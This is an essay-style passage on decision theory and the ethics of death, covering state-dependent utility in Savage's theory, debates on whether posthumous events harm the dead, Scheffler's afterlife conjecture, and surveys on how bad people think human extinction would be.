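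Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and that x dollars have a utility of x for him if she lives. If she died, he would be downhearted and enjoy money only half as much. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. Savage's method assumes that money is worth the same to him in both cases, so a theorist using it would conclude from this two-to-one ratio that he puts her chance of survival at two-thirds.

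Baccelli describes three other ways Mr Smith might react to her death:

| Mr Smith if his wife died | Utility of x dollars then | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Devastated: nothing matters to him | The same for any x | She is certain to live |
| Cautious: he takes fewer risks | √x | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic: he would rather not have money | −x | Her death is less likely than something impossible |

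The cautious Mr Smith might compare a bet on her death with a bet on an event that can occur only if she lives and that he thinks has a 10% chance. If each bet pays $100, the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If each pays $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. Judging by his choices, he would seem to think her death less likely than the other event when the stakes are large, but more likely when they are small.

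The cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist could discover that something was wrong. But the downhearted and devastated husbands satisfy every axiom, and the theorist gets an answer that is precise but wrong. The devastated husband resembles a woman who gives no weight to money after her own death. She would sign away her entire estate for a small payment during her lifetime, and so would a woman who was certain to survive.

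Savage replied that the example describes the consequences too briefly. For Mr Smith, winning $50 with his wife alive and winning $50 with her dead are different consequences, which can have different utilities. This is reasonable for life insurance, since money to look after a wood after its owner's death differs from money she can spend herself. It also fits Savage's view that a consequence can include anything the person cares about.

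But redescribing the consequences adds to the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires people to rank. One such act gives Mr Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her, and no real bet could show how he ranks it. Baccelli adds that redescription would remove every conceivable case of state-dependent utility. Savage's axioms would then no longer exclude anyone like the cautious husband, although Savage presented them as conditions that a person's preferences could violate.

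Some decision theorists give up on separating beliefs from utilities. An insurer who only wants to know how much cover the woman will buy can use the ratio of 1/33. But Mrs Smith needs to know how likely she is to survive, and her husband's bets reflect both how likely he thinks that is and how he would feel about money without her.

Baccelli favours a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which uses hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. One could ask the woman to suppose she has an even chance of dying this year, and to divide 200 between the money she will have if she lives and the money she will leave if she dies. If her weight is 3, she should choose 50 and 150. If her weight is 1, she should choose 100 and 100, even if she really thinks her chance of dying is 2.9%. Once the theorist knows her weight, he or she can infer her belief from the insurance she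 buys.

The full method also asks people to compare options with different stated probabilities for the same event. For example, the woman might compare leaving 150 when her chance of dying is one-half with leaving 300 when it is one-tenth. Baccelli points out that nobody can make this choice by betting, since a person acts on the beliefs she has and can't choose different ones along with a bet. He concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that choices alone can't reveal.

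We can't infer every belief, even from hypothetical choices. A woman who gives no weight to money after her death would keep all 200 for the case in which she lives. We could tell from her answer that she signed away her estate because she didn't care what happened to it, not because she was sure of surviving. But we couldn't tell from any of her bets how likely she thought she was to die.

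## Can events after a person's death be good or bad for that person?

A woman who buys life insurance to pay for the upkeep of her wood prefers that it still be standing after she dies. Decision theory can describe this preference, but it doesn't determine whether the wood's survival affects her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. Preference and welfare can differ in ordinary choices too. A man who gives his sister a kidney prefers the outcome in which she recovers and he has one kidney, but he may be worse off for it.

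The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes a common way to measure what an event is worth to a person, called comparativism:

value of an event for S = value of S's life with the event − value of S's life without it

In the entry's example, Hilda dies at 25 after a life worth 250. If she had lived, she would have had 25 more good years, worth 250, and then five years of suffering, worth −50. Her life would have been worth 450 in total, so the value of her death for her is 250 − 450 = −200.

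Whether an event after a person's death can be good or bad for them depends on what counts toward their well-being. Suppose a woman wants a wood to be preserved, but it is felled after she dies. If only pleasure and pain count, the felling has a value of 0 for her. If fulfilled desires count too, the felling can be bad for her. Say her pleasures come to 80, and her wish adds 10 if it comes true and subtracts 10 if it doesn't. Her total is then 70 if the wood is felled and 90 if it isn't, so the felling has a value of 70 − 90 = −20 for her.

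### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we are absent once it comes. If he was right, nothing that happens after death can matter to the dead person either. One can set out the argument for later events as follows:

1. An event can affect a person only by causing something to happen to her.
2. Nothing can happen to a person while she does not exist.
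3. A dead person does not exist.
4. An event cannot cause anything to happen before it occurs.
5. So an event after her death never affects her.
6. An event harms a person only if it affects her at some time.
7. So an event after her death cannot harm her.

People who believe in an afterlife will reject step 3. Most philosophers in this debate accept it and question step 1 or step 6.

Epicurus also thought that an event harms us only if it makes us suffer. This is hard to believe, because a coma that deprives someone of a week of good life is bad for her even though it causes her no pain. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, similarly argues that dying is bad because of the life it takes away.

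This is a good reply about death, but it doesn't show that felling the wood afterwards is bad for the woman. Death deprives her of experiences she would have had, whereas the felling deprives her of none. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can agree that an early death is terrible and still deny that anything that happens after it is bad for her.

Nagel therefore needs another argument, and he starts by challenging the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying were true, it would be no misfortune for a man if his friends betrayed him and mocked him behind his back, as long as he never suffered for it. Nor would it matter to him if his executor ignored his will, or if people came to believe after his death that his brother had written all his books. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, rather than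 betrayal being bad merely because discovering it makes us unhappy.

He adds the case of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. The man doesn't mind his condition, and a baby in the same condition would not be unfortunate. We pity him because of who he was and what he could have become, so we can't judge his misfortune only by how he feels now.

The argument from discovery is weaker than it looks. People are also unhappy when they learn of an earthquake in a distant country, and it makes sense to say this is because the earthquake is bad. It doesn't follow that the earthquake was bad *for them* before they heard about it. Their distress shows that they cared about its victims. To show that the betrayed man is worse off, and not just that he would object, Nagel has to rely on our judgement about the case itself. Many people share that judgement,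 and the widespread refusal to enter the experience machine may reflect a similar one.

### Welfare as getting what one wants

According to desire-fulfilment theories of welfare, the secret betrayal is bad for the man because he wanted loyal friends and didn't have them. These theories say that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes them from hedonistic theories, which say that the best life is the happiest one, and objective list theories, which say that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

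The simplest desire theory counts every desire, whether or not anyone feels satisfied when it is fulfilled, so it allows for posthumous harm. The woman wanted the wood to stand, so cutting it down after her death is bad for her.

But the same theory has trouble with another of Parfit's examples. You meet a stranger on a train who has what people believe is a fatal disease. You feel sorry for him and strongly want him to be cured. You never meet again, and later, unknown to you, he is cured. The theory implies that his recovery makes your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory. (The detail of the train comes from an earlier passage in the same book, as Heathwood (2020) notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*.)

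Your utility function can give a stranger's recovery a higher number without implying that it benefits you. Treating that number as a measure of your welfare also makes it hard to explain how you could sacrifice anything. Suppose you could spend your savings on the stranger's treatment or on a house, and you choose the treatment because you want him to live more than you want the house. If welfare is getting what you most want, you have done what is best for you and given up nothing on balance. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed restricting this theory of welfare because of that problem.

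### Which desires count?

Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. If you want a stranger to recover, that desire is about his life, so its fulfilment doesn't benefit you. But your desire not to be deceived is about your own life, so a secret betrayal harms you.

It can be hard to tell which desires are about one's own life. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can never again hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is terrible for the child but not bad for Parfit. He could say that he wanted to live *the life of someone whose children do well*, but this only rephrases a wish about his children. Similarly, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but this isn't a real change in Confucius.

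Suppose instead that the children of Parfit's exile fail because of mistakes he made in raising them. One can't find work because of the education his father chose, and another becomes a petty thief. Being a successful parent was one of the things the exile most wanted from his own life. He wasn't one, so he has had a worse life, even though he will never know it.

Parfit argues that it makes no difference if the exile's children fail only after he has died. He would never have learned of their failure anyway, and his death only guarantees this. So if their failure can harm him while he is alive and unaware of it, a failure after his death can harm him too. An Epicurean will answer that death also removes the person who was ignorant, so nobody is left to harm. Parfit's argument shows that ignorance can't be what makes the difference, but this objection needs a separate answer.

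On Parfit's theory, whether the loss of the wood harms the woman depends on exactly what she wanted. If she wanted the wood to survive, cutting it down is like the avalanche and does not harm her. If she wanted to be the person who saved it, and a merchant cuts it down because she drafted her will badly, she has failed at something she wanted to do with her life.

Overvold's stricter restriction counts only desires for states of affairs that cannot hold at a given time unless the person exists at that time. This excludes desires for the stranger's recovery and for anything after the person's death. The table compares the theories for four things you might want, assuming you get each of them and never find out.

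| What you want | Only experiences count | Every desire counts | Parfit's restriction | Overvold's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To have friends who are loyal behind your back | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| That the stranger recovers | No benefit | Benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| To have raised your children well, as their lives after your death will show | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit | No benefit |
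| That your team wins the final | No benefit | Benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Heathwood argues against both restrictions with an example like the one in the last row. Many people's wish for their team to win is as strong, and as much a part of who they are, as their wishes about their own lives, and a win seems to be a good thing in their lives. He points out that hedonists count the pleasure people take in a win, and sees no reason why a desire theory should ignore the corresponding desire. This is plausible for a fan who watches the match but less clear for one who dies an hour before it starts, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the pleasure.

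Another way to exclude the stranger is to count only what enters the person's experience. Parfit discusses one version, Preference-Hedonism, on which the best experiences are the ones a person prefers, even if they are not the most pleasant. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric, so on this view his life went better without them. Preference-Hedonism rules out posthumous harm, but it also implies that a betrayal the man never notices doesn't harm him. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that the betrayal does harm him can't exclude the stranger this way.

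The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the option of counting only goals that the person achieves or fails to achieve. The woman worked to protect the wood, so its survival might be her achievement, but the stranger's recovery is not yours because you did nothing for him. This restriction seems to fit the examples better than the others do, but it makes posthumous harm much rarer than the simple theory does. Heathwood writes that what he calls the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution.

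### When does the harm happen?

Suppose that from the age of 30 until her death at 86, the woman wants the wood to remain standing, and that someone cuts it down 40 years after she dies. If this is bad for her, one would expect it to be bad for her at some time.

By the time the trees come down, there is nobody whose life could be going badly, which is a problem for the obvious answer that the harm happens then or afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that lacking good things, as the dead woman might be said to, is not enough to be harmed, since a shoe lacks them too and isn't harmed. To be worse off at a time, something must be able to have good and bad things happen to it at that time.

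The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg held that posthumous events harm the living person. On Pitcher's view, the felling makes the woman worse off from age 30 to 86, the years when she wanted the wood to survive. Pitcher denied that this requires the felling to change the past, using an example from 1983 that Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*. If the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, the explosion would make it true that Reagan was already the penultimate president in 1983, but it would not cause anything to happen that year.

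James Stacey Taylor objects to this in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012). According to Olick's review of the book, Taylor accepts that we can describe someone as a murderer when the proof emerges after her death. But he thinks that being worse off is a different kind of property, one that something has to cause.

Whether he is right depends on what welfare is. Hedonists think being worse off means having unpleasant experiences, which a later event can't produce without backwards causation, so the objection works for them. Desire theorists think it means that something one wants is not the case. A later event can make that so, just as it can make a prediction false, so the objection gives them little reason to change their minds.

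Pitcher's answer still has the odd consequence that when the woman is 50 and the wood is thriving, her life is already going worse than it seems because of something that will happen 76 years later. Nagel avoids this by suggesting that although we can say exactly when and where a person lived, we can't always say when and where her misfortunes happened. He notes in a footnote that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though it makes no sense to ask when this was true.

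Comparativism supports a similar answer. The felling can make the woman's life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been, without making any part of it worse while she lived it. This requires giving up the idea that every harm happens at a particular time, which is natural for a stubbed toe that is bad for as long as it throbs, but less compelling for a life's work that fails.

Taylor, like Ernest Partridge before him, holds that posthumous harm never happens. He tries to explain why so many people think otherwise by distinguishing a harm *to* a person, which makes her experiences worse, from a harm *for* a person, which only thwarts her interests. On his view, when the wood comes down, the woman's project fails but her welfare stays the same. Olick suspects there may be no real difference between the two kinds of harm, since our projects are still ours when they are about other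 people. But there is a difference if people can want things for reasons unrelated to their own welfare, and the example of the stranger on the train suggests that they can. Taylor's distinction doesn't show, however, that the woman's project was unrelated to her welfare in this way.

### Boonin's argument

The fullest recent defence of posthumous harm is David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019). Timmerman's review of the book, *David Boonin* (2022), describes its opening example. The painter Clyfford Still spent most of his career trying to ensure that his art would either stay together in one museum or be locked away from the public forever. About thirty years after his death, he got his wish. Boonin argues that this was good for Still, and that splitting up the roughly 2,400 works and selling them around the world would have harmed him.

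His argument has three premises:

1. One person can harm another without the victim feeling it.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desire harms that person.
3. If so, it is possible to harm people after they are dead.

To support the first premise, Boonin imagines that Carol has promised to be faithful to Bob but secretly cheats on him. Bob never finds out, and his experiences are the same as if she had been faithful. Boonin expects most readers to agree that Carol harms him. To support the second, he considers other explanations of the harm, such as that Bob now has false beliefs, and argues against each. The third follows fairly easily, because people have desires about what happens after their deaths, and others can frustrate those desires.

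To deal with the case of the stranger on the train, Boonin limits the second premise to desires for things relevant to the person's life. This gives the right result for Still, whose paintings were his life's work. But "relevant" serves much the same purpose as "about one's own life" in Parfit's theory, and it is just as hard to define.

Like Pitcher, Boonin thinks the victim is the living person who had the desire. He answers the worry about backwards causation by comparing posthumous harm to a case where Carol cheats on Bob in a distant city. In his view, she harms Bob at that moment, although no physical cause could reach him instantly. Anyone who accepts this harm can't reject posthumous harm just because it breaks the rules of physical causation. Timmerman thinks the comparison works, but he also sees in it a possible argument against desire theories in general, since a reader could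 decide that Carol doesn't harm Bob either.

Timmerman's main criticism is that the book will persuade few people who don't already lean towards a desire theory. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, is more optimistic. She points out that an objective list might include honest relationships, so someone who rejects desire theories could still agree that Carol harms Bob, and then extend this to the dead. Chan says that someone who thinks Carol wrongs Bob by breaking her promise, whether or not she harms him, will also end up with strong moral reasons to respect the dead. That is true, but it is weaker than Boonin's conclusion that such acts make the dead person's life go worse.

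### Does a life keep its value after death?

So far the question has been whether later events can change how well a life went. Christopher Frugé, in *Permanent Value*, asks whether even a good life is still good for someone who has died. He considers a view he calls temporal nihilism, on which nothing has value for a person when she isn't alive. On this view, a happy childhood is good for a person while she lives but stops being good for her when she dies.

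Frugé compares welfare to a bank balance. A person can deposit banknotes and still have the money long after the notes are gone, but she can also lose it. Similarly, a past event can lose its value for someone. He adapts an example in which a five-year-old plans to ride a roller coaster at 50. At 50, the person rides one, mostly to please their younger self. By 70, they have no interest in roller coasters, and the ride no longer has any value for them. If an event's value for a person depends on what she currently cares about, that value seems to vanish at death, when she stops caring about anything.

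Frugé replies that a desire stops counting only if the person *abandons* it, for example by losing interest or taking up another project. The 70-year-old has abandoned the desire to ride a roller coaster, but dying does not amount to abandoning a desire. In his main example, Anima spends her life saving species from extinction until an accident kills her, and doctors freeze her body and revive her a thousand years later. Throughout, her opponents are deliberately wiping species out. Frugé thinks it would be strange if the extinctions were bad for her before and after the thousand years but not during them. And if they are bad for her during that time, he argues, they should still be bad for her even if she is never revived.

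This might not be so strange. Someone who agrees with Pitcher can say that the extinctions harm Anima when she cares about species, both before the accident and after she wakes. If she never wakes, they harm only Anima as she was before the accident.

Frugé also has to say who the value belongs to once the person is dead. He tentatively suggests that the person continues to exist as an abstract object, without thoughts or feelings. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists numbers, along with boulders and shoes, among the things that nothing can harm, and the abstract Anima seems to have more in common with a number than with the woman who saved species. One can avoid the problem by holding that a life's value has no date. It would then always be true that Anima's life was worth a certain amount, even if she no longer existed. Frugé thinks this concedes what the nihilist claims, since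 nothing would be good for Anima *now*. It is less clear whether that is worth worrying about.

### Do the wishes of the dead matter anyway?

Even if Taylor is right that nothing can harm the dead, the woman's executor, who promised her on her deathbed to carry out her will, could still have reasons to do so. Nagel thinks breaking such a promise is wrong because it injures the dead person. But as Chan notes, many people think breaking a promise is wrong even when it harms nobody.

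The living also benefit from a practice of respecting wills. The woman can make plans for the wood, and stop worrying about it, only if she can trust others to carry them out. This is a good reason for courts to enforce wills, but it gives the executor less reason to obey a will he could secretly burn, though the promise would still bind him.

These reasons don't cover every case. Williams (2018) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Don Herzog to let the law treat defamation of the dead as a harm to them. In one example, a woman's children accuse her in her obituary of abusing them. If the accusations are false, the children have lied to their readers, but many people would consider their mother the main victim. The children may never have promised her anything about her obituary.

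The disagreement has practical consequences for organ donation. If using a dead person's organs against her wishes can't harm her, it isn't obvious that doctors should need her consent in advance. According to Chan, Boonin compares taking organs from a dead person who had refused to donate with taking an organ from a living person who would never notice. Taylor thinks officials should record people's wishes and follow them unless there is a good reason not to. Olick wonders whether a refusal would ever be honored under this rule, since the reason for overriding it is usually to save someone's life.

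Boonin faces the opposite difficulty of limiting how much the dead can demand. In the late 1700s, the cemeteries of Paris were overflowing, and the city moved the bones to what are now the Catacombs, where tourists visit them. Chan thinks the long dead would probably have objected, though the living clearly gained. Boonin suggests comparing the strength of the desires on each side, but the dead greatly outnumber the living, so, as Chan points out, their wishes could guide much of what we do. Someone who thinks only promises bind us to the dead can avoid this result, since few Parisians had promised anything to people who died centuries before they were born.

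## Is there reason to care about futures one will have no part in?

The woman with the wood cares about people who will walk in it after she is dead. Suppose her brother doesn't care what happens after his own death. Both of them can satisfy every axiom of decision theory, so the theory permits both attitudes. Whether either of them has a *reason* to feel that way is a separate question, and some philosophers think it has no answer.

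### Hume on what reason can criticise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. He thought we can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. In his view, a preference is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief.

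Modern followers of Hume usually add that a person's preferences should be consistent, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are one account of what that requires. A Humean can therefore object if the brother claims to be indifferent to everything after his death but pays extra for a gravestone because he wants it to last. She can also object if he is indifferent to the wood only because he wrongly believes it is already dying. But if he is well informed and consistent, she has no further objection. Nor could she object if the woman ruined herself for the wood.

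### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit thought this was too permissive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man knows that the pain will be his and that it will hurt as much as on any other day. He doesn't think Tuesdays are special. But on Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday.

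If the agony is 100 units of pain and the ache is 1, his utilities on Monday are 0 for the agony and −1 for the ache. These numbers satisfy the axioms. Parfit still thought the preference was irrational, because there is no reason to mind a pain less just because it falls on a Tuesday.

A Humean can find some fault with this man. Once Tuesday comes, he hates the pain as anyone would, so he would pay a small fee on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and a much larger one on Tuesday morning to move it back. But this only shows that his preferences conflict over time. If the hospital allowed no changes after Monday, he would lose no money and would still be choosing agony for no reason. The philosopher Sharon Street defends the Humean view by arguing that a perfectly consistent person of this kind would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our first impression that he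 is irrational.

Indifference to everything after one's death would be equally arbitrary in some people. Suppose a father would pay $1,000 now to spare his daughter a year of pain. The only treatment is an operation she can't have for ten years, and he has a 0.6 chance of living that long. If he is indifferent to everything after his death, the operation is worth only 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 to him. If his doctor then tells him that he has a month to live, it is worth nothing to him. His daughter would suffer just as much whether he was alive or not, so it is hard to see why his death should matter more than the day of the week.

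But death, unlike Tuesday, ends a person's experiences and his chances to act, and on many views nothing that happens later can benefit or harm him. If the woman's brother cares only about his own experiences, he has a principled reason to stop caring when they end. The comparison with Tuesdays is a good argument against someone like the father, who cares about another person for her own sake and then stops at an arbitrary date, but it gives the brother no reason to start caring about anyone. Parfit thought that the daughter's pain gives everyone a reason to care, whatever they want, but Humeans deny this.

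### Thirty days after your death

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, tries a different approach, which starts from what people already value. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal life span, but that thirty days after your death an asteroid would destroy the earth. Scheffler thinks few people would say that this didn't matter because they wouldn't be there. (By "the afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.)

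He also thinks many of the things people do would seem less worth doing. The value of a cure for cancer lies mostly in the people it would save over many years, and the asteroid would remove most of that value. People would also be less keen to have children, reform institutions or carry on a tradition. But cancer researchers already know that they will probably die before anyone finds a cure, and this doesn't stop them.

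A simple model shows how much of this is surprising. Write the value of a project as

value = a + q · b

where a is what the work is worth even if nobody lives later, b is the extra value it has if later people benefit, and q is the chance that they will. Suppose a is 10 and b is 90 for the researcher, and she could spend her time gardening instead, which is worth 40 either way. If q is 1, research is worth 100 and she should do it. If q is 0, it is worth 10 and she should garden. She should switch when q falls below one-third. Her own death does not appear in the formula.

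Scheffler accepts that giving up on a goal one can't reach is unremarkable. He finds it more remarkable that b matters so much to her, even though most of it will come after she is dead.

### A world without births

The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which would be horrifying even if humanity survived. To set this aside, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, and the last generation grows old. In the novel, people fall into apathy and despair, and even sex loses much of its appeal. The narrator still tries to enjoy books, food, wine and nature, but rarely manages to.

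Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. In the model, a would fall as well as b. He suggests that even reading a novel or eating a good meal may get part of its significance from our sense that a human life has a place in a longer history.

If the conjecture is true, the existence of strangers who aren't yet born matters more to us, in one respect, than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die within about a century, and this doesn't make people think their work is pointless. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new will replace them.

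People in that world might mainly be worried about who would look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that they would still be in despair even if robots could provide all the care they needed. The despair might also come from the shock of learning that there would be no more births, whereas we all grow up knowing that we will die. He doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel any better. Both replies are plausible, but as Scheffler admits, they are guesses about how people would feel in a situation nobody has faced.

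The conjecture so far concerns only people's *confidence* that others will live later, and a drug could produce that confidence. Scheffler imagines that an all-powerful being offers the last generation a choice between restoring human fertility and giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe it has been restored. He thinks we would not regard these as equally good. The researcher wants people to use her cure, and falsely believing that they will does not give her what she wants. Preferring restored fertility to the drug is like choosing the pill that cures a friend over the one that makes you believe he is well.

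Scheffler notes that some things would keep their value for us in an infertile world, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship. A person who cared only about these things could accept his whole argument and still have no reason to care about later generations. The argument gives everyone else a reason that a Humean can accept, because the reason depends on what the person already wants. For example, if you value finding a cure for people in the next century, you have a reason to want people to exist then.

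### Dying sooner so that others can live later

It is less clear that such a reason is unselfish. Scheffler says he would rather die sooner, with humanity surviving him, than live longer as the only person on earth. But he admits this is mostly because a life alone would seem worthless to him. He would still choose to die sooner if everyone else were going to die whatever he did.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a better test to him. You can die sooner and have humanity continue long after you, or live to old age and have humanity end when you do. Either way, you would have company for the rest of your life. If the first option means dying at 60 and the second means dying at 90, then by choosing the first you give up 30 years of life for a future you won't see.

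Even this doesn't quite separate the two motives, because if Scheffler is right, you would spend those 30 years in despair. We can fix this by adding that you will forget the choice and believe that humanity will continue. If you only wanted your own life to feel worthwhile, you should then choose to live to 90.

### Four replies to Scheffler

Scheffler's lectures appeared in 2013 as the book *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Kolodny. According to John Cottingham's review, Wolf questions whether the end of humanity should undermine our faith in what we do. She grants that people would be badly shaken at first but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

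Wolf and Scheffler both discuss a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework either way.

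Alvy is a problem for Scheffler because, if the end of humanity makes our activities pointless, it is not obvious why it should matter when the end comes. Scheffler says we need humanity to last for a long time but not forever, and he isn't sure we have a reason for this. He suspects we don't know how to think about billions of years. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* makes a similar distinction between being demoralised because these are the last days and because there will be a last day.

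The model helps to show where Wolf is right. The value b, which comes from benefits to later people, does depend on how long humanity lasts. A cure that would save a million lives a year is worth far more with a thousand years left than with fifty, so the researcher has a reason, apart from mood, to care when humanity ends. But a cure with fifty years left would still save fifty million people. And the value a, which includes the enjoyment of music or the comfort a nurse gives a patient, doesn't seem to depend on when humanity ends at all. Scheffler may be right that people would stop enjoying music, but this could be because they were grieving, not because they had learned that music was worth less. He accepts that they might be making a mistake, though he finds this hard to believe about projects like cancer research.

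Frankfurt also thinks that after the news we would still value the things we value for their own sake. He doubts that our desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler suggests, since we may have it simply because natural selection gave it to us. But this would explain where the desire came from, not what it is a desire for. Scheffler makes this point about parents, whose love for their children is still love even if evolution explains it.

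The title of Shiffrin's reply, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, points to an ambiguity in what people want to last. The woman might want later people to love her wood, or she might be content if they loved something, even if they had felled the wood to make room for it. Scheffler thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, but also want humanity to survive even if it doesn't share them. He doubts that we would find it as good if another intelligent species replaced us, although it might be some consolation.

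Kolodny's reply concerns a puzzle about the fear of death. Notes on Kolodny's reply (2014) explains that Scheffler thinks we fear death partly because it extinguishes us, not only because it deprives us of good things. But Scheffler also thinks that people who never died could not live lives in which things mattered to them. We would then fear death even though the alternative was no better. Kolodny argues that the fear of being extinguished can't be self-interested in the usual way, as the fear of missing out on future goods is. If he is right, some of our attitudes, even to our own deaths, are not about how well our lives will go.

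A person might also care about humanity's future without expecting to contribute anything to it. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that the reason to care comes from our attachment to humanity rather than from what we contribute to its well-being. This helps explain why people whose work will leave no trace can still have reason to care. A retired bus driver may have no projects that depend on the twenty-third century but still be appalled at the thought that no humans will be alive then.

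### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Scheffler speculates about how people would react, while Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed them in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. The researchers then used a thought experiment from Parfit to find out why people think so. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers asked those who did whether the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, was greater than the second, between 80% and 100% dying.

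Parfit thought that the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying is greater than the difference between no one dying and 80% dying, even though it involves a quarter as many deaths. His reason was that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, while extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. He expected most people to disagree.

He was right about most people. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, in several versions of the question.

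| What participants considered | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people killed | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras killed | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people made sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People killed, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People killed, but survivors eventually have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% thinking the second difference was greater in the basic version and 77% in the last. Among people who considered reducing the risk of extinction the most important cause, 24 of 28 thought so even in the basic version.

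The other participants may still have cared about later generations. Let each percentage point of the population killed count as a loss of 1, and let F be the further loss if nobody lives later. The first difference is then 80 and the second is 20 + F, so the second is greater only if F is more than 60. Someone who thought that losing the whole future of humanity was as bad as killing half of everyone alive would still have chosen the first difference. The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who chose the second, so some participants may not have thought about the future until reminded.

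The sterility question is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world. The British result gives him some support, since twice as many people thought the second difference was greater when nobody had to die. The American increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Even in Britain, about half the participants thought it was worse for most people to become sterile than for the rest to become sterile too. They may have been thinking of couples who wanted children. Scheffler's conjecture is also about how people would feel in an infertile world, and their moral judgements about such a world may not predict their feelings in it.

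In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of an American sample and 70% of a Chinese sample thought it would be bad for humanity to go extinct within the next 100 years. Fewer than one in ten in each sample thought it would be good, and the rest were neutral. These answers partly reflect ordinary fear, since many people could expect such an event to kill them or their children. But participants tended to think extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered, and two of their strongest reasons were the loss of all human progress and a failure to protect future generations.

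Participants gave these reasons only limited weight. When Americans ranked eight problems for society to address, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be the highest priority. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about safeguarding the future.

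### The ship that can never send word back

People who live after your death might still find your letters or visit your grave. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people who are much further out of reach. A ship leaves for a distant group of galaxies at nearly the speed of light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no signal the passengers send after they arrive and found a colony could ever reach us. Would it be worth helping them go, purely for the sake of the people who will live there?

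One might say no because we shouldn't believe in things nobody could ever detect. Yudkowsky replies that we don't need a separate belief in the colony, because general laws of physics that we have tested many times imply that a ship continues to exist when it passes out of range. To believe that it vanished, we would have to add another law.

An extra law makes a theory less probable. If one favours shorter programs, as AIXI does, each extra bit halves the probability. If adding a rule that ships vanish at the horizon takes 20 bits, the theory with the rule is about a million times less probable than the theory without it. A billion extra galaxies lower the probability by almost nothing, because the same program describes them all.

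*The Fabric of Real Things* argues that we can think about particular people with whom we have lost all contact because we can trace a causal link to them from something we have seen. For example, we saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and the ship went over the horizon. A mother whose daughter is on board still knows whom she is worried about.

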